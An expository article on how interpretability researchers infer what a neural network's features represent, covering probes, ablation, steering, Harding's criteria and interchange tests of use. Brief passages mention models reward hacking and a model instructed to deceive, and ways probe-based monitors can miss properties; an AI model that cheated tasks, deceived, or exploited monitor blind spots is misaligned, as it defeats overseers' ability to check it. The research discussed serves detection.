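# What a neural network's use of a feature shows about what the feature represents

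## The inference from use to representation

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules written by a programmer. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the program does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody designs the resulting inner steps or can read them off from the settings, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work them out. They look for a part of the network's internal activity that correlates with a recognisable property, such as the language of a sentence, then change that part and watch the output. If the output changes in the expected way, they usually conclude that the network represents the property, meaning that some state inside the network stands for it.

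Philosophers have long argued about when a conclusion of this kind is justified for brains. The question now matters in practice for neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the AI company Anthropic's latest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey adds that tools for translating internal activity into text already underlie some of the company's monitors, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. How well these monitors work depends on whether the internal activity represents what the text describes.

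### Activations and features

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and transforms it into a new one, which it passes on. The new vector is the layer's activation for a given input. A language model computes one activation at every layer for each word, or piece of a word, in its input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe that activations hold rich information about the computation but are opaque to humans.

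Suppose a language model correctly says that January is in summer in Sydney and in winter in Oslo. Something in its activations must differ between the two cities. Suppose researchers suspect that a particular part of the activations represents that a city is in the southern hemisphere. A part of the activations that may represent something is called a feature.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several current uses of the word "feature". A feature may be a single neuron, which is one entry in the activation vector. It may also be a direction, which is a fixed list of weights **v**, one for each entry, chosen so that the weighted sum of the entries varies with the property. In the example, that sum would be high for Sydney and Cape Town and low for Oslo and Cairo. The word now most often refers to a latent of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that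 researchers train to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent, and researchers label it afterwards by looking at the inputs on which its weight is high.

Researchers disagree about which of these units to study. The case for dictionaries rests on the superposition hypothesis, that a network has more features than neurons and so spreads each feature over many neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for this hypothesis. It estimates, from preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, that roughly nine in ten neurons have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately). Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about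 as well as trained methods do.

The question of representation arises whichever side is right, because a label is a hypothesis about what a unit stands for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. Replacing labels with whole sentences does not solve this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built natural language autoencoders from two language models, one that turns an activation into a description and one that turns the description back into an activation. The two are trained together so that the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions are readable and often informative, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that they also contain verifiably false claims about the input, at a rate that further training does not reduce.

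### What a probe establishes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the activations. For the hemisphere example, they would collect a few thousand sentences that each name a city, record the activation for each, and train a classifier on most of the activations to output the probability that the city is southern. Then they would test it on the rest. If it does well on those, the property is decodable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a burst of such work between 2016 and 2019, which catalogued the properties researchers could extract from a layer, such as syntactic categories and sentence length.

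The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, states exactly what a successful probe shows, using a quantity from information theory. Let Z be the property label and h the activation, both varying over the inputs. Their mutual information is

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Here H(Z), the entropy of Z, is the uncertainty, in bits, about the label before anyone looks at the activation. H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is how much an observer learns about the property from the activation.

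Nobody can calculate H(Z|h) directly for a real network, since that would take the true probability of each label given every possible activation. The probe's loss puts a ceiling on it. The loss (cross-entropy) is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. In expectation it equals H(Z|h) plus a penalty for the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, and that penalty is never negative. So the expected loss is at least H(Z|h), and therefore

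I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If half of the test sentences name southern cities, H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe gives probability 0.9 to one of the two answers each time and is right on 90% of the sentences. Its loss is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.469 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.531 bits about the hemisphere (up to the sampling error of a finite test). If the probe were right just as often but always gave its answer a probability of 0.99, its loss would rise to 0.677 bits and the lower bound would fall to 0.323 bits. The activations would be the same in both cases, so the bound would fall only because the probe was worse.

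Accuracy alone can be very misleading. If only one sentence in ten in the test set named a southern city, a probe that ignored the activation and always gave "northern" a probability of 0.9 would have the same 90% accuracy and 0.469-bit loss as before. But H(Z) would now also be 0.469 bits, so the lower bound on the information would be zero.

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the eye, where the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view but needs a great deal of further processing to reveal it. Similarly, a decoder that has learned where Sydney is can get the hemisphere from the word "Sydney" in the input. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries. When a linear probe succeeds, the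 information is present in a format that later layers could easily use.

A probe cannot show whether the rest of the network uses the information that the probe picks up. Researchers add the probe themselves, and the rest of the network could ignore all of that information.

### Three ways to intervene

To find out what the network depends on, researchers change its activations during a run. An ablation removes a feature or sets it to an uninformative value. For example, researchers can fix the hemisphere feature at its average over all cities and check whether the model still says that January is a summer month in Sydney. Steering pushes the activation along the feature's direction. *RealControlBench* (2026) writes this as h̃ = h + λ**v**, where **v** is the direction and λ sets the strength. With a large enough λ, the model might describe January in Oslo as a summer month. In an interchange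 intervention, researchers run the model on a sentence about Sydney, record the feature's value, and insert that value while the model processes the same sentence about Oslo. If the model now places Oslo's summer in January, its answer depends on the feature.

Steering often sets a feature to values it never has on ordinary inputs, and the network's response to those values may reveal little about how it normally works. An interchange uses a value that the network computed on a real input, but combining that value with the rest of the activation for another input can still produce a state that would not otherwise occur.

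Probes and interventions can give opposite results for the same activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the objects' activations, but replacing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding activations flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. These activations may carry intermediate signals that later layers use to work out the number. An experimenter using only probes would have picked the wrong layer. Interventions alone would have identified the right one, but not what kind of information it held.

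### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, a representation is usually an internal encoding of the data. Landau and Keren (2026) defend this engineering usage as flexible and productive in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Baker and colleagues note that on the most permissive version, any non-constant function of the data counts as a representation, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. If the word means only this, a successful probe already shows that the model represents the hemisphere, and we don't need to infer it from how the model uses the feature.

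Philosophers of cognitive science use the word "representation" for something that helps explain what a system does. In an example Harding imagines, BERT, a language model from 2018, has to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model has misidentified "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it is a familiar kind of explanation, and it makes sense only if some state inside BERT can represent a word as a verb and can do so mistakenly. Such a claim about representation also implies that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property.

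A representation in this sense has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing and that acts on the rest of the network. The content is what the state represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, so that the word sometimes names a direction in the activations and sometimes a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. The slip is easy to make and it hides the problem. "We found the southern-hemisphere feature" sounds like a report about a vehicle, yet it has already assigned the content. (Here "feature" always means the vehicle, or a candidate for one.)

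Harding adds that the primary vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across the inputs of a task. For her, a single activation cannot be the vehicle on its own, because a value of 3.7 along some direction carries no information about Sydney until we know what values other cities produce.

Writers often start with the engineering sense of "representation" and end with the philosophical one. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a report by the interpretability company Goodfire, is about models that earn a high score by cheating at the task. Its summary describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect the signal, which are useful for catching cheating. But a signal can accompany cheating without being the model's knowledge that it is cheating, so the claim that models "know" needs evidence beyond the probes' success.

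### The inference, step by step

Written out for one feature and one property, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The property is decodable: a probe predicts it from the activations on inputs that the probe was not trained on.
2. The network's behaviour depends on the feature: when researchers intervene on the feature, the output changes.
3. So the network uses information about the property. *(Needs a further premise.)*
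4. So the feature represents that property of the world. *(Needs a further premise.)*

The opening two steps are experimental findings, and each needs its own experiment, as the counting models show.

If intervening on a feature changes the output, this shows that the network uses the feature's information about a property only if the output changed because that information changed, and the network relies on that information at the feature's ordinary values. Activations carry information about many things at once. For example, a direction that separates Sydney from Oslo by hemisphere may also carry information about warmth, in which case ablating it would remove both. If the model's answers about January then got worse, the loss of either could be the cause.

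Even if the network uses the information a feature carries, the last step needs a premise about what determines the feature's content. Without one, we can't conclude that the feature represents the hemisphere rather than some other property that the same cities share. Baker and colleagues raise the same difficulty about cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world, or a bit of texture, and correlation does not show which. For language models, the alternative is often a property of text. Williams and colleagues ask whether these models represent facts about real-world entities or only the syntactic and distributional properties of words. A feature that represented "city whose name often occurs near *January* and *beach*" could pass the same probe test as one that represented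 the southern hemisphere, and the same interventions on it could change the same answers.

Even if both descriptions fit every experiment so far, they lead to different predictions about new cases. Suppose the model reads a story about an invented town in southern Chile whose name occurs in no other text. The feature should be active if it tracks hemispheres, but inactive if it tracks which words occur together with the name, since the name has no earlier occurrences. Anyone who relies on the feature outside the data on which researchers tested it is assuming that one of the descriptions is correct.

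Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation on some input to misrepresent the property.

She offers them as building blocks that different theories of representation can share, without claiming that they are necessary and sufficient, and she gives separate formal tests for use and misrepresentation. A probe gives evidence about information and a well-designed intervention gives evidence about use, but neither gives evidence about misrepresentation as researchers ordinarily run them.

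Baker and colleagues give an example of misrepresentation that no measure of information detects. A person puts on prism glasses that flip the image, and at first reaches left for a cup that is on the right. Their visual states carry as much information about the cup's position as anyone else's, since each position still produces a distinct state, but those states now misrepresent where the cup is. An account of what the hemisphere feature represents also needs a standard for when the feature is in error. Suppose the feature is strongly active on a sentence about Oslo. Either it has misrepresented Oslo as southern, or it never represented the southern hemisphere and its actual content includes Oslo as well. The probe's accuracy and the effects of the interventions are compatible with both interpretations.

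## What it means for a network to use a feature

A network uses a feature when its computation depends on the feature at the values the feature has for ordinary inputs. A change in the output after an intervention isn't enough to show this. An output that stays the same doesn't rule it out either, since the network can depend on information that changing its activations along one direction doesn't affect.

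### Decodable properties that do not drive behaviour

People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of a share they still own, than after a realised loss, such as selling a share for less than they paid. Economists call this the realisation effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for it in language models in *Representation Without Control*. The models' answers depended on how a prompt described the outcome, but the models wagered more after larger realised losses, whereas people wager less.

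Walsh and Barkett then studied the activations of one model, Gemma 3 4B. They wrote 756 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt described an open outcome and the other a settled one. They recorded the activations at layer 18 and subtracted the average for open prompts from the average for settled ones, which gave a direction. On 756 new pairs, the settled prompt scored higher along this direction than its partner 91.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment choice, the figure was 80.6%.

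Next they steered along this direction while the model answered 648 prompts, most of which asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs or a similar choice. If the model relied on the direction to choose a wager, pushing towards "settled" and pushing towards "open" should have had opposite effects. But the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they pushed, and the median change was zero at every strength. The direction also didn't predict behaviour without steering. Within matched pairs, the difference between the two prompts along the direction had almost no correlation with the difference in wagers (r = 0.072) or in a separate risk rating (r = 0.001).

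This is good evidence that the direction doesn't control the wagers, but weaker evidence that the model makes no use of the difference between open and settled outcomes. Walsh and Barkett steered at only one layer and one position in the text, and their check on the method showed a weak effect. When they asked the model to label each scenario as paper or realised, steering strongly towards "realised" raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Steering along this direction may just be a poor way to change the model's information about whether an outcome is settled.

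A probe can find a direction that recovers a property well but is poor for steering the output. Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ = Z + n and h₂ = n, where Z is the property and n is unrelated variation. The best linear probe computes h₁ − h₂, which recovers Z exactly. If the next layer computes h₁ + h₂, which equals Z + 2n, the output depends on Z. But steering along the probe's direction raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so the sum and the output stay the same even though the network uses information about Z.

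*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports failures of this general kind. Probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target, but their directions did not work as interventions. In a small transformer, this happened even when the training data covered every possible case. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, did much better when the researchers chose the penalty by how well the interventions worked. The penalty steers a probe away from directions along which the activations hardly vary, such as h₁ − h₂ in the example when n is large.

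The same procedure can also succeed in one model and fail in another. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle images and text, each with a layer where a probe was informative. Intervening along a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B but no reliable effect in BAGEL, where intervening on 16 directions at once did not help either.

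Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, most of what the probe relies on may be irrelevant to the network. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a published probe for truth in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to deceive when answering "True" or "False" to factual statements. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating features from both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only features changed the probe's reading the most.

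Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, sort such findings into grades. A property is *weakly decodable* if a linear probe predicts it on new inputs from the same distribution. This is a low bar. If a robot's training examples only ever asked it to pick up a red mug, a probe for "height of the target object" could pass by always giving the height of the red mug. The property is *strongly decodable* if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right value after researchers change the inputs that the property depends on, for example by asking for a blue bowl instead. It is *steerable* if editing the activation has the same effect on behaviour as a real change in the property. For a linear probe with weights **w**, the edit is

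h̃ = h + ((Z′ − Z) / ‖**w**‖²) **w**

where Z is the property's present value and Z′ the new one. This is the smallest change to h that makes the probe's reading move from Z to Z′. The model should then act as it would on an input where Z′ was true.

They tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The property was task progress, measured as the fraction of time left until the task is done. A linear probe at an early layer predicted it very well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). But when they changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", the probe's prediction hardly changed, although the arm had made no progress with any apple. So the property was weakly but not strongly decodable with that probe. They trained a second probe on swapped instructions at a deeper layer. Its prediction did change with the swap,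 but it fit much worse (R² = 0.33). Because its training included such swaps, its success mainly shows that the activations carry information about the wording.

When Bhardwaj and colleagues edited the early layer to move the progress reading forward by a fifth of the task, probes at later layers showed no change, and the arm's movements did not come to resemble those from later in the task. They tried only one direction, layer and size of edit, so the result is narrow. A simpler test in their appendix gives better evidence of a feature going unused. In all ten trials, a robot told to fetch a different fruit still reached for the original one. The activations carry information about the instruction, but the choice of target doesn't depend on it.

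The probe was still useful for detecting failures. A detector that flagged trials where decoded progress had stalled was competitive with detectors trained on labelled failures. An engineer who only wants to monitor a robot needs a signal that correlates with failure, whether or not the robot's controller uses that signal.

### Harding's test of use

Harding defines use without relying on one probe's direction. The test is to reduce the information that an activation carries about a property, leave everything else about the activation alone, and see whether the network does worse at its task. Harding's main task is to define "reduce the information" and "everything else."

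A single activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding it, and a probe is a way of decoding. So Harding measures the information in an activation h by the certainty of a probe's answer. Let g(h) be the probabilities that a probe g assigns to the possible labels, and H their entropy. If the hemisphere probe gives Sydney a probability of 0.95 of being southern, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If an intervention brings that probability down to 0.6, the entropy rises to 0.97 bits, and the activation now carries less information relative to that probe. (The measure concerns only how certain the probe is. A confident wrong answer counts as just as much information as a confident right one.)

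But the later layers of the network need not decode the hemisphere in the way that this probe does. Nobody can look up how they do it, so Harding requires the intervention, which she writes as a function a, to work against every plausible way of doing it:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers

She calls this the ablate condition. The control condition covers everything else. For every other property Y, and every plausible probe g_Y for it, the probe's answers before and after the intervention should be almost the same:

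D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a probe for warm climates gives Sydney a probability of 0.8 before the intervention and 0.78 after. The divergence is about 0.002 bits, which is close enough to zero to meet the condition. If the probability fell to 0.5, the divergence would be 0.28 bits, and the intervention would fail the condition.

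On Harding's definition, the network uses the information about a property on a given input if an intervention that meets both conditions makes the output worse by the task's measure of success.

Neither condition is easy to meet. To check the ablate condition, researchers need to know which probes are plausible. Harding suggests that the probes should match the later layers in architecture and be no more complex than necessary, but she leaves open exactly which probes qualify. If researchers leave out the kind of decoding the network performs, the information survives the intervention, the output stays good, and they wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information.

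Iterative null-space projection, a common technique for removing a property from a network's activations, can leave some information about the property behind. Researchers train a linear probe to detect the property, delete whatever the probe relies on from the activation, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe succeeds. A nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might be able to recover it too.

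The control condition guards against the opposite mistake, concluding that a network uses a feature when it doesn't. Harding imagines BERT filling in the verb in "The man with the children … at us" and choosing the singular "waves" over the plural "wave". Researchers delete the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT loses its preference. They conclude that it was using grammatical number. But the deletion may also have scrambled the information about which words depend on which, and that may be why BERT lost its preference.

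The number of other properties one could check is unlimited, and researchers can train probes for only some of them. The probes' directions also overlap, so deleting one property disturbs others. Some overlap is unavoidable if there are more properties than entries in the activation vector. Null-space projection disturbs other properties more than necessary, because it continues until the probe can predict the deleted property no better than chance, while the ablate condition requires only some increase in uncertainty.

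Harding suggests that researchers train many probes and treat them as a sample of the plausible ones. She also suggests that they control at least for the properties that appear in rival explanations, keep the change to the activation small, and compare its side effects with those of random changes of the same size. The verdict then becomes a matter of degree, which she considers a virtue.

### Association, control, sufficiency and use

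Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, use interchange interventions instead of trying to delete information with a designed intervention. They ask how much of the natural difference in the network's behaviour on two inputs transfers with the feature's value.

Researchers can make four distinct claims about a feature. *Association* means that the feature correlates with a property on new inputs. *Control* means that setting the feature to a known value changes the model's behaviour as predicted. *Sufficiency* means that the feature's ordinary values are enough to produce the behaviour. *Use* means that the model's own computation depends on the feature. Researchers often show association and control and then write as if they had shown use.

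The tests work on pairs of inputs. In one set of experiments the comparison input c₀ is a question about something the model knows, say a famous film, and the target input c₁ is a question of the same type about a film it doesn't know. The behaviour is abstention, meaning that the model gives no substantive answer. Let f₀ and f₁ be the values that the feature takes on the two inputs, and let Y(c, f) be the behaviour on input c when researchers set the feature to f. The natural contrast is the average difference in behaviour when nobody intervenes:

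Δ = E[Y(c₁, f₁) − Y(c₀, f₀)]

*Installation* puts the target's value into the comparison input, and *removal* puts the comparison's value into the target input. Che and Li express each as a fraction of the natural contrast:

installation = E[Y(c₀, f₁) − Y(c₀, f₀)] / Δ

removal = E[Y(c₁, f₁) − Y(c₁, f₀)] / Δ

Installation measures sufficiency. If it equals 1, the feature's value alone turns the behaviour on known films into the behaviour on unknown ones. Removal is a measure of use. A further measure of use is *rescue*, which starts with an edit to an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour on the target input. Researchers then put the feature back to its ordinary value and leave the earlier edit in place. If Y_U is the behaviour after the earlier edit alone, and Y_UR the behaviour once they have also restored the feature, then

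rescue = E[Y_UR − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, f₁) − Y_U]

Rescue is the share of the damage that restoring the feature repairs. Che and Li measure how strongly a network uses a feature by the larger of removal and rescue.

Che and Li's main case is a sparse-autoencoder latent in Gemma 2 2B that Javier Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. The latent tends to be active when a question names an unknown film, city, song or basketball player, and steering with it makes the model abstain more often. Che and Li reproduced both findings. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the published steering method raised abstention from 33.0% to 79.0%.

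The steering sets the latent to about 118, but the latent never exceeded 31.7 on ordinary questions, so this result alone may not show how the model normally decides that it doesn't know something. On 400 new questions, Che and Li set the latent to 15.5, a high but ordinary value (about the 95th percentile). Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting the latent to 118 at the same single position raised abstention by 12.0 points. The rest of the published effect presumably comes from also steering at every later position in the prompt.

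The companion latent, which is active for known entities, did no better. Over 500 pairs, the model was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used a video game's common name than when it used a rare abbreviation. Copying the whole activation from the common-name question into the abbreviation question recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. So the helpful information was at that place in the network, but this latent didn't carry it.

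Che and Li tested whether the method can detect an effect at ordinary values. They set a direction for refusing instructions to its average value on refused prompts, and refusals rose by 29 points.

They then ran the paired tests on five candidates, including simple directions computed as the average activation for unknown entities minus the average for known ones.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
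|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Subject–verb agreement features (Pythia 70M) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The figures for the two latents are uncertain because they come from 148 pairs. The interval for installing the unknown-entity latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so that latent could account for a moderate part of the contrast, but not plausibly for most of it.

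The agreement features are an example of a clear pass. Samuel Marks and colleagues had linked these 147 autoencoder features, spread over six places in a very small language model, to the choice between singular and plural verbs ("the nurse is", "the nurses are"). Che and Li tested them on nouns not used in the original search. Copying the features' values from a singular phrase to a plural one reproduced 95% of the difference in the model's preference between the two verb forms, and copying in the other direction removed 95% of it.

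Even this result depends on how researchers write the values into the network. The figures in the table come from adding the features' dictionary vectors to the activation in the required amounts. Those vectors overlap, so when Che and Li ran the autoencoder on the edited activation, it did not return exactly the intended values. They then searched for a change to the activation that would make the autoencoder return those values almost exactly. With this method, installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. The more exact method did worse because the later layers receive the activation, not the autoencoder's output, and two edits that produce the same feature values can still give those layers different inputs. A claim that the network uses a feature therefore has to specify the edit as well as the feature.

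### Sufficient but not necessary, and the reverse

The known–unknown directions in Llama and Gemma came from the same procedure and have the same label, but installation has the larger effect in Llama and removal has the larger effect in Gemma. Llama abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and on 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a contrast of 179. With the "unknown" value installed in the known questions, it abstained on 280, so installation produced (280 − 120)/179, or 89%, of the contrast. With the "known" value installed in the unknown questions, it abstained on 287, so removal eliminated only (299 − 287)/179, or 7%. In Gemma, removal eliminated 61% of the contrast and installation produced 27%.

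We would expect both patterns if the direction is only one of several parts that matter. Suppose two components carry the information. If the "unknown" value in either one is enough to make the model abstain, installing it in one triggers abstention, but removing it from one changes nothing because the other still has it. This resembles the pattern in Llama. If the model abstains only when both components have that value, installing it in one has no effect, but removing it from one stops the abstention, which is closer to the pattern in Gemma.

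This explanation doesn't fully fit the results. If either component were enough in Llama, and the earlier edit had knocked out both, restoring one should have repaired all the damage, but restoring the direction repaired only 26%.

A network can use a feature even if removing that feature has little effect. Similarly, a hospital with a standby generator uses mains electricity every day, though its lights stay on when somebody cuts the mains. Che and Li cite earlier studies in which researchers ablated an attention layer or a single attention head and later components compensated. They suggest that this may explain the weak effect of removal in Llama and the weak rescues in both models.

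The same problem affects Harding's definition. If a backup takes over when researchers remove the information, the output doesn't get worse, so the definition, taken literally, implies that the network wasn't using the information. Harding mentions backup mechanisms as a practical difficulty and suggests looking at how the intervention changes the prediction after each subsequent layer, not just the final output. That would catch a loss that later layers repair. It wouldn't help if a second copy of the information had been in use in parallel all along, because no layer would show a loss. Researchers would then have to find the second copy and intervene on both.

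### Why steering can work on a feature that the network does not use

Steering with the unknown-entity latent, by contrast, has a strong effect, but there is hardly any sign that the network uses the latent. This is probably because steering puts the network into states it never otherwise enters.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. Because a model's vocabulary is finite, its possible prompts are countable, and so are the activations they produce. These activations take up no volume in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector has probability zero of landing exactly on one. The proof covers the usual steering vectors, which are made by subtracting one average activation from another. Even if a vector were chosen to match a natural activation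 at one word, the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem is weaker evidence about use than it seems, because it concerns exact equality and so would hold even for a push far too small to have any effect. The relevant questions are how far the steered state is from natural ones and whether the network processes it differently. Mishra and colleagues find large distances in three open models when they search for prompts that would reproduce steered activations. Che and Li's measurements are more direct evidence of distance, since the published steering set the latent to almost four times its highest ordinary value.

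*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that gentler interventions also push activations outside their natural range. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Copying the first coordinate of an activation at (r, 0) into one at (0, r) gives (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc, although each of its coordinates is within the normal range. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this problem. The paper also tests three common methods in language models (adding a difference of averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping learned parts of the activation between inputs). All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other.

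Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, any change **v** with W**v** = 0 does not affect the result. Other changes made by the intervention activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on all natural inputs of the relevant kind.

They give an example small enough to check by hand. An activation has four entries and feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

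- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three units and puts the input in class A if the total is above zero. There are two natural activations of class A and two of class B. An experimenter subtracts the average B activation from the average A activation, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this vector to the B activations to turn them into A.

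| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering makes the network put both inputs in class A. But for (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is zero on every natural activation. So, at least for this input, steering works through a mechanism that the network never uses on natural activations. An experimenter who looked only at the outputs would mistake this mechanism for the way the network normally recognises class A.

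A hidden pathway can also affect the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number representing the context. With the steered activation, the network outputs A when that number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. With natural activations, it never outputs C when the number is below 1. An experimenter who tests only contexts below 0.75 would miss this difference.

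An appendix to the same paper has a case that causes trouble for Che and Li's tests as well. The output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and on every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ make a difference. Take the natural activations (1, 1, 1, 1), where y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1), where y = −1. Copying h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), where y = −1. Copying it the other way gives (3, 1, −1, −1), where y = 1. Installation and removal would both come out at exactly 1, with values taken from real inputs, for a feature whose contribution always cancels out.

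Grant and colleagues think such perfect balance is unlikely in practice. Still, the case shows that a test of use needs values that are ordinary both on their own and in combination with the rest of the activation. Che and Li acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to the particular edits they made.

Steering can also mislead because the unit that researchers push may not be the one that normally produces the effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained sparse autoencoders on a toy network that represents 32 properties in 8 dimensions. The network stored some properties in pairs, as opposite ends of one direction. One dictionary entry pointed along such a direction, and its latent was active on every input that had the property at the positive end. By the usual geometric measure, the entry also matched the property at the negative end almost perfectly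 (cosine similarity 0.9997), but its latent was never active when that property was present. Ablating the latent therefore had no effect on that property, but forcing the latent to a negative value, which it never takes by itself, switched the property on.

In five such pairs, Bal found that steering affected its target 143 to 310 times as strongly as everything else, while ablation had no effect. The toy network does use the direction, but the latent, as the autoencoder computes it, has no role for the second property. A monitor that tracked the latent would therefore miss that property every time. In a small check on GPT-2, one of seven well-matched latents was never active when its concept was present.

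### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose training interventions to stay near the activations that the network produces by itself. They apply this to distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of an activation to swap between inputs so that the output changes as a simpler model of the task predicts. The method comes from work on causal abstraction, which tries to match parts of a network to the variables of such a model. Training ordinarily rewards the method only for producing the right output, so it can learn a swap that does so in a way the network normally wouldn't.

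Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a swap should produce an activation that stands for "class A, context 2". They collect natural activations from inputs that really are class A in context 2, and average them to get a target **t**. If **ĥ** is the activation after the swap, the penalty is

L = ½‖**ĥ** − **t**‖² − ½ cos(**ĥ**, **t**)

which is small when the two are close together and point the same way. A further setting decides how much the penalty counts against getting the output right.

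In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on the penalty reduced the divergence without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. Grant and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with ten classes, using only a version of the penalty for training. The distance between intervened and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The interventions also transferred better to classes they had not been trained on. Runs with less divergence in training tended to do better on the new classes.

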